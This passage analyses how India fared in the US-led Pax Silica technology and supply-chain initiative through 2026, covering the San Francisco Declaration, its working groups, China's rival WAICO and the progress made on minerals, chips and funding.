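The Foundry School is a training programme for entrepreneurs, engineers and managers in advanced manufacturing. Helberg signed a memorandum with Stanford University's president, Jonathan Levin, to develop seminars and a curriculum. He argued that advanced manufacturing was "not yet well established as a standalone field of study". Stanford would develop the material first, and leading universities in other Pax Silica countries could adopt it later.

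Indian universities should be eligible, but the June announcements did not name any as partners. The subject would suit India well, because its engineers have long experience of designing chips and very little of running a chip factory, where thousands of process steps must be kept within tiny tolerances. To learn that, they would need time in a working plant as well as a curriculum, and Tata's partner PSMC is more likely than Stanford to provide that time. Bean wants the programme to expand to meet developing countries' demand for technical training, which governments emphasised at India's summit in February.

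Helberg also presented an economic security zone in the Philippines as the first of a network of manufacturing hubs, and announced plans for another in Kazakhstan to secure minerals. The Philippines signed the Declaration two months after India and Kazakhstan four months after, but both got a named project before India did, so projects did not follow the order of signing. India may not have wanted such a zone, since it already has subsidised sites for chips and magnets.

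### Is the group too loose?

By June, critics were describing Pax Silica as non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its choice of members. ORF America had already called the selection "a bit haphazard" in December, listing Canada, Taiwan, the EU and India as worrying omissions. India and the EU had since signed, and Taiwan had found a way to take part. Canada had still not signed, despite its minerals and advanced AI research, and neither had Mexico.

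Some of the new members also did not fit Helberg's earlier descriptions of a group for chipmakers and advanced manufacturers. Panama's canal and Chile's copper are useful to an AI supply chain, but El Salvador's membership is harder to explain.

Bean, a fellow at ORF America, replies that the looseness is useful. He describes a "hub-and-spoke model", in which every partner signs the same Declaration and the United States then makes separate agreements to suit each. Washington can ask one partner for minerals and another for engineers or shipping routes. In his view, the membership is broad because AI depends on chips, cables, energy and minerals, and no country has all of them. He considers Pax Silica the "best-placed" initiative of its kind for keeping the United States ahead in technology.

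This is a good answer to the charge that the group lacks focus, but it does not explain Canada's absence, because a group that chose partners for what they can supply would want Canadian minerals. The model also has a drawback for India, whose most useful links may be with members other than the United States. An Indian magnet maker needs oxide from Australia and manufacturing know-how from Japan, and bilateral agreements with Washington provide neither.

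Bean finds "few tangible outcomes to date" and warns that Pax Silica will lose relevance unless partners see clear benefits. He wants to see investment announcements, mineral purchase contracts, construction or specific funding from Congress by the group's first anniversary in December 2026. A long-term contract for rare earth oxide would help India's carmakers more than a place in the second phase of Pax Pass.

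## July to December 2026: the San Francisco Declaration and Helberg's return

On 16 July 2026, three weeks after the Washington summit, 29 states signed the charter of the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed such an organisation in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, although IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) presents WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica. The two groups now court some of the same governments.

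### What China offers

China describes WAICO as an intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the UN Charter and share its benefits among members. President Xi Jinping called it China's answer on behalf of the Global South. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and announced an AI weather system for 30 countries. He said China would also set up AI application centres with ASEAN (the association of south-east Asian states), the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS.

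For a poor country with no chips or minerals to sell, this is a more useful offer than Pax Silica. A better storm forecast helps farmers there right away. But the training is modest. If China shared the places equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than 40. India has little need of these places, since it has already trained about 68,000 students on chip-design software alone.

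WAICO's members reportedly include Russia, Pakistan, Iran, several Central Asian states and parts of Africa and Latin America. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and IANS reports that other countries may follow its example. The agency also warns of a Cold War-style split into digital worlds centred on Washington and Beijing. Kazakhstan's double membership is evidence against such a split for now, since neither power has excluded it for joining the other's group.

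IANS does not list India among WAICO's members, and it is unclear whether the Indian government has considered joining. India has reasons to stay away, because Pakistan is a member and Xi claims to speak for the Global South, a role India claimed for itself at the February summit.

India could still take part in some of the same projects through BRICS, whose leaders it hosted in September. The leaders issued the *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (El Ciudadano, 2026). Pax Silica would not prevent China from opening one of its BRICS centres in India, but American chip rules might. An Indian data centre would need a US licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company running the BRICS centre.

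### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November Helberg convened a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco, where ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026), an ANI report on the State Department's announcement.

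The San Francisco Declaration starts from a principle that Helberg had promoted since the launch, that economic security is fundamental to national security. It then describes two kinds of asset to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software and materials, as well as the knowledge and manufacturing capabilities behind them. The signatories are concerned about technology that would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, transport, communications and energy networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

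The State Department now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the earlier texts used "AI". Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at almost everything, but here the term refers to much the same supply chain of minerals, chips, energy and data centres as before.

| Subject | Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive technology | No definition | A broad description that includes knowledge and production inputs |
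| Infrastructure | Trusted telecoms, cables and data centres | Also ports, terminals, energy networks and logistics platforms |
| Enforcement | Cooperation in enforcing national policies | Stronger enforcement of national policies |
| Pressure from other states | Excessive dependencies and non-market practices | The same, plus economic coercion and hostile control |
| China | No mention | No mention |
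| Follow-up | No standing bodies | Working groups |

India has therefore agreed to somewhat more than it did in February, mostly on protecting technology. The inclusion of knowledge matters particularly to India, which has few chipmaking secrets of its own but many engineers who know other companies' secrets. A Chinese chipmaker might, for example, hire a team in Bengaluru that had designed processors for an American firm. Before November, an Indian official could have treated this as a matter between the engineers and their old employer. Washington could now cite a text in which India called the protection of such knowledge "a shared endeavour", though India would still decide what to do under its own law.

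The additions on infrastructure should be easier for India to accept, since it has its own reasons to protect its grid and ports from cyberattacks. The signatories also want to prevent unauthorised exposure of data that passes through these systems. They probably had Chinese equipment and software in mind, but an Indian ministry could raise the same concern about an American cloud company.

The San Francisco Declaration restores, in a different form, some of the harsher language on China that negotiators removed in December 2025. It keeps the milder complaint about "excessive dependencies" but also recognises the need to address economic coercion and refers to hostile actors.

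There is no sign of an agreed list of hostile actors. Washington would put Russia on such a list, but India would not. If an Indian company sold chipmaking equipment to a Russian customer, the two governments could disagree about whether the sale went against the declaration, and each could cite its wording in support.

The new commitments are also limited in practice. The signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding system for restricting exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on the Financial Times. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) adds that the signatories published no list of banned suppliers. India can keep the exemption it created this year for foreign investors with small Chinese shareholdings.

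India got little in return on access to technology. The signatories mention mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies, but this is no firmer than the earlier promise to "endeavor" to provide it. As Makhana Mornings points out, India received no investment, manufacturing contract or automatic right to controlled technology. Singapore fared worse, because a new US rule requiring a licence to sell it advanced AI chips took effect four days after it signed as one of the "aligned partners".

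### Five working groups

The most important change may be the working groups. The signatories said they intended to set them up, and the State Department's accompanying announcement proposed five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in major industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

Until now, India could sign a Pax Silica text and then do nothing until the next summit. Working groups need officials who attend, read drafts and take positions. They give India a way to influence the rules, which it lacked when it joined because the founders had already settled the Declaration. They also give Washington a regular opportunity to ask what India has done.

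The first group could become awkward for MeitY, which is preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation. American officials could use the meetings to argue that a proposed duty on AI developers would hold back innovation, and to remind India of its pledge in the bilateral addendum. India could make its case to other governments that regulate technology companies, such as the United Kingdom and Australia, so it would not have to argue with Washington alone.

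A common control list is most likely to emerge from the group on security and resilience. Members could begin by comparing their national lists, which would be harmless. If they then agreed that everyone should control a particular chemical or machine, India would have to decide whether to change SCOMET, its own export control list. No government has committed to adopting common controls.

The hubs group probably concerns industrial zones like the one planned in the Philippines. Tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against that zone, which would be as large as 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026). India has not announced a Pax Silica zone, but the protests may be relevant because any large site there would also need land, water and electricity that people already use.

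### Why only ten signed

The ten governments that signed in San Francisco were the first ten to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. Sweden, which joined next, in March, was not among them. Helberg called the meeting a retreat for founders, so he seems to have counted India as the last founder.

This makes India's late arrival look less important. Critics had warned that joining after the others would reduce India's influence, and when India Gazette quoted Helberg in June calling India one of the first ten members, the description sounded like a courtesy. By November, those ten were signing a text that the other members had not yet signed. If India had waited another month to join, it might well have been left out of that group.

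The advantage may not last long. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign in the same week, but it is not yet clear whether they did. Some EU governments worried that Washington's proposals were too broad and could restrict Europe's technology policy and freedom to regulate.

France had objected more strongly to Pax Silica in the summer. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a report in China's Global Times, cites a Euronews account of French criticism that the initiative was an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Global Times has good reason to publicise a quarrel between Washington and Paris, but the European concern about autonomy is real, and Indian critics share it.

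The Netherlands is the most significant absentee, because ASML builds the most important chipmaking machines there. Helberg told the Financial Times that chip designs, chipmaking machines and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries, and that the signatories now regard the security of all three as a shared responsibility. A plan to protect chipmaking technology would have a large gap without the Dutch, although they already have their own export controls.

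Pax Silica now has an inner group, but belonging to it does not improve access to American chips. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates still need licences for advanced processors.

### Beijing objects

China's foreign ministry reacted more openly than it had in February, when its spokespeople did not mention India's signature. According to 凤凰网, a spokesperson said on 16 November that AI was the common property of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive "small circles". Nine days later, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) used the same phrase and accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

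The state newspaper argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of a market. It has a point about costs, since refineries outside China are more expensive to build and run. But Indian carmakers were short of magnets in 2025 because Beijing restricted exports, and they would gladly have kept buying from China. The text also contains no export ban, so "blockading" is an odd description of it.

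Neither the spokesperson nor the newspaper singled out India. Beijing may see little reason to confront India over a text aimed mainly at strengthening cooperation with Washington, especially when relations between China and India have been improving.

### What has come of the February promises

The table compares the areas of work India and the United States named in the bilateral addendum with the main developments since then and their origins.

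| Promise | Main developments | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | A bilateral minerals agreement, about three months after the signing; small-scale magnet production in India | Talks that began before Pax Silica; Indian state support |
| Chip plants | Three packaging plants in production by July; two more approved in May; Semicon 2.0 approved in July | India's own subsidy programme and the companies |
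| Data centres | Google's planned $15 billion hub; projects by Reliance, Adani and Tata | Mainly company decisions |
| Access to compute | A spoken assurance in June that Washington would not cut off technology already provided | Talks before the Pax Silica summit; India's favourable export status dates from 2018 |
| Joint research | The Foundry School with Stanford, which offers training and has no named Indian partner | Pax Silica |
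| Venture capital | Unclear, with no agreed measure of progress | Hard to attribute |

Most of the visible progress comes from projects that companies chose to build before India signed, though those companies may welcome its membership. The Indian cabinet approved Micron's packaging plant in 2023 and Tata's chip factory at Dholera in early 2024. Google announced the Visakhapatnam hub in October 2025, two months before Pax Silica began.

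The case for giving the February documents some credit is stronger on minerals. The two governments announced their minerals agreement after India joined Pax Silica, and Helberg had made mineral processing part of its purpose. But the governments had already signed a memorandum on critical minerals under the Biden administration, and Rubio and Jaishankar discussed formalising their cooperation more than two weeks before the ceremony. Pax Silica may have sped up an agreement that was coming anyway.

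The June assurance on access is the most closely tied to membership, because Krishnan asked for it while he was in Washington for the Pax Silica summit. India could have raised the matter through its embassy, but a senior visit gave the request more weight.

The effect on research and venture capital is the hardest to judge. If an American fund invested in a Bengaluru chip start-up this autumn, the Semicon 2.0 subsidies, India's easier investment rules or the start-up's product might have attracted it. Few investors would credit a diplomatic statement. A rise in American investment in Indian AI companies relative to similar companies elsewhere would be better evidence, but it would not separate the effect of the addendum from that of the trade deal announced in the same month.

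Ten months is also a short time in these industries. A magnet plant started on the day of the ceremony would probably still be unfinished, so the absence of a new Pax Silica factory in India proves very little. Purchase contracts and loans are a fairer test because companies and governments can agree on them long before anything is built. The Philippines, by comparison, had a named industrial zone about two months after it signed the Declaration.

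The United States has been slow to provide funding to anyone. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from the records it examined how much money Congress had approved for the $250 million Pax Silica Fund, or how much the government had committed or spent.

The funding for Pax Pass, the cargo project in Panama, is also unclear. The State Department had proposed up to $50 million, but the public grant listing gave estimated total funding of $0 while allowing for as many as three awards of up to $50 million each. Bureaucracy Times cautions that the zero does not prove the money was unavailable, and it may only be a field left blank on a form. An Indian company hoping for support from the later phases still has no budget to plan around.

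Congress has begun to take an interest in Pax Silica. A Senate committee's explanatory statement on 2027 spending calls for a State Department strategy that addresses it. Such statements are not law, but legislators who ask for a strategy can later ask what the spending achieved. A programme with its own budget line would also be more likely to survive a change of president, which matters to partners deciding whether to rely on it.

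### Helberg in India

Helberg returned to India from 5 to 7 December. A US official told ANI that Washington wanted to deepen economic and technology cooperation with India under Pax Silica, according to Webindia123's *US Under Secy Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg To Visit India December 5-7* (2026) lists the planned subjects as semiconductors, AI, critical minerals, advanced manufacturing and secure supply chains.

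The outcome is not yet known, including whether the two governments reached any agreement. The announced agenda is nearly as broad as Pax Silica, so it gives little idea of what either side expected to settle.

The State Department runs Pax Silica, so Helberg can offer India some things without much help from the rest of the government. He could propose an Indian university for the Foundry School, include India in the next phase of Pax Pass, or support an Indian official to lead one of the working groups. Money would be harder to offer because the department needs Congress for the fund.

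Helberg has the least control over chips, because the Commerce Department decides which countries need licences. India wants to keep its present good access. A written assurance from Helberg would improve on the spoken one from June, but it would be worth much more if the Commerce Department agreed to it.

India could also offer to open more of its magnet and chip-materials projects to companies from other member countries, or to share information about attempts to smuggle AI chips through its territory. Sharing that information would address Washington's main worry about chip exports and could help India stay off the list of countries that need licences.

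Hindustan Times' *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026) repeated Helberg's February description of the Declaration as "not merely an agreement on paper". India has signed four texts connected with the initiative since February, including the Declaration. A contract for Australian rare earth oxide or a loan for an Indian refinery would support his description more than a fifth text would.
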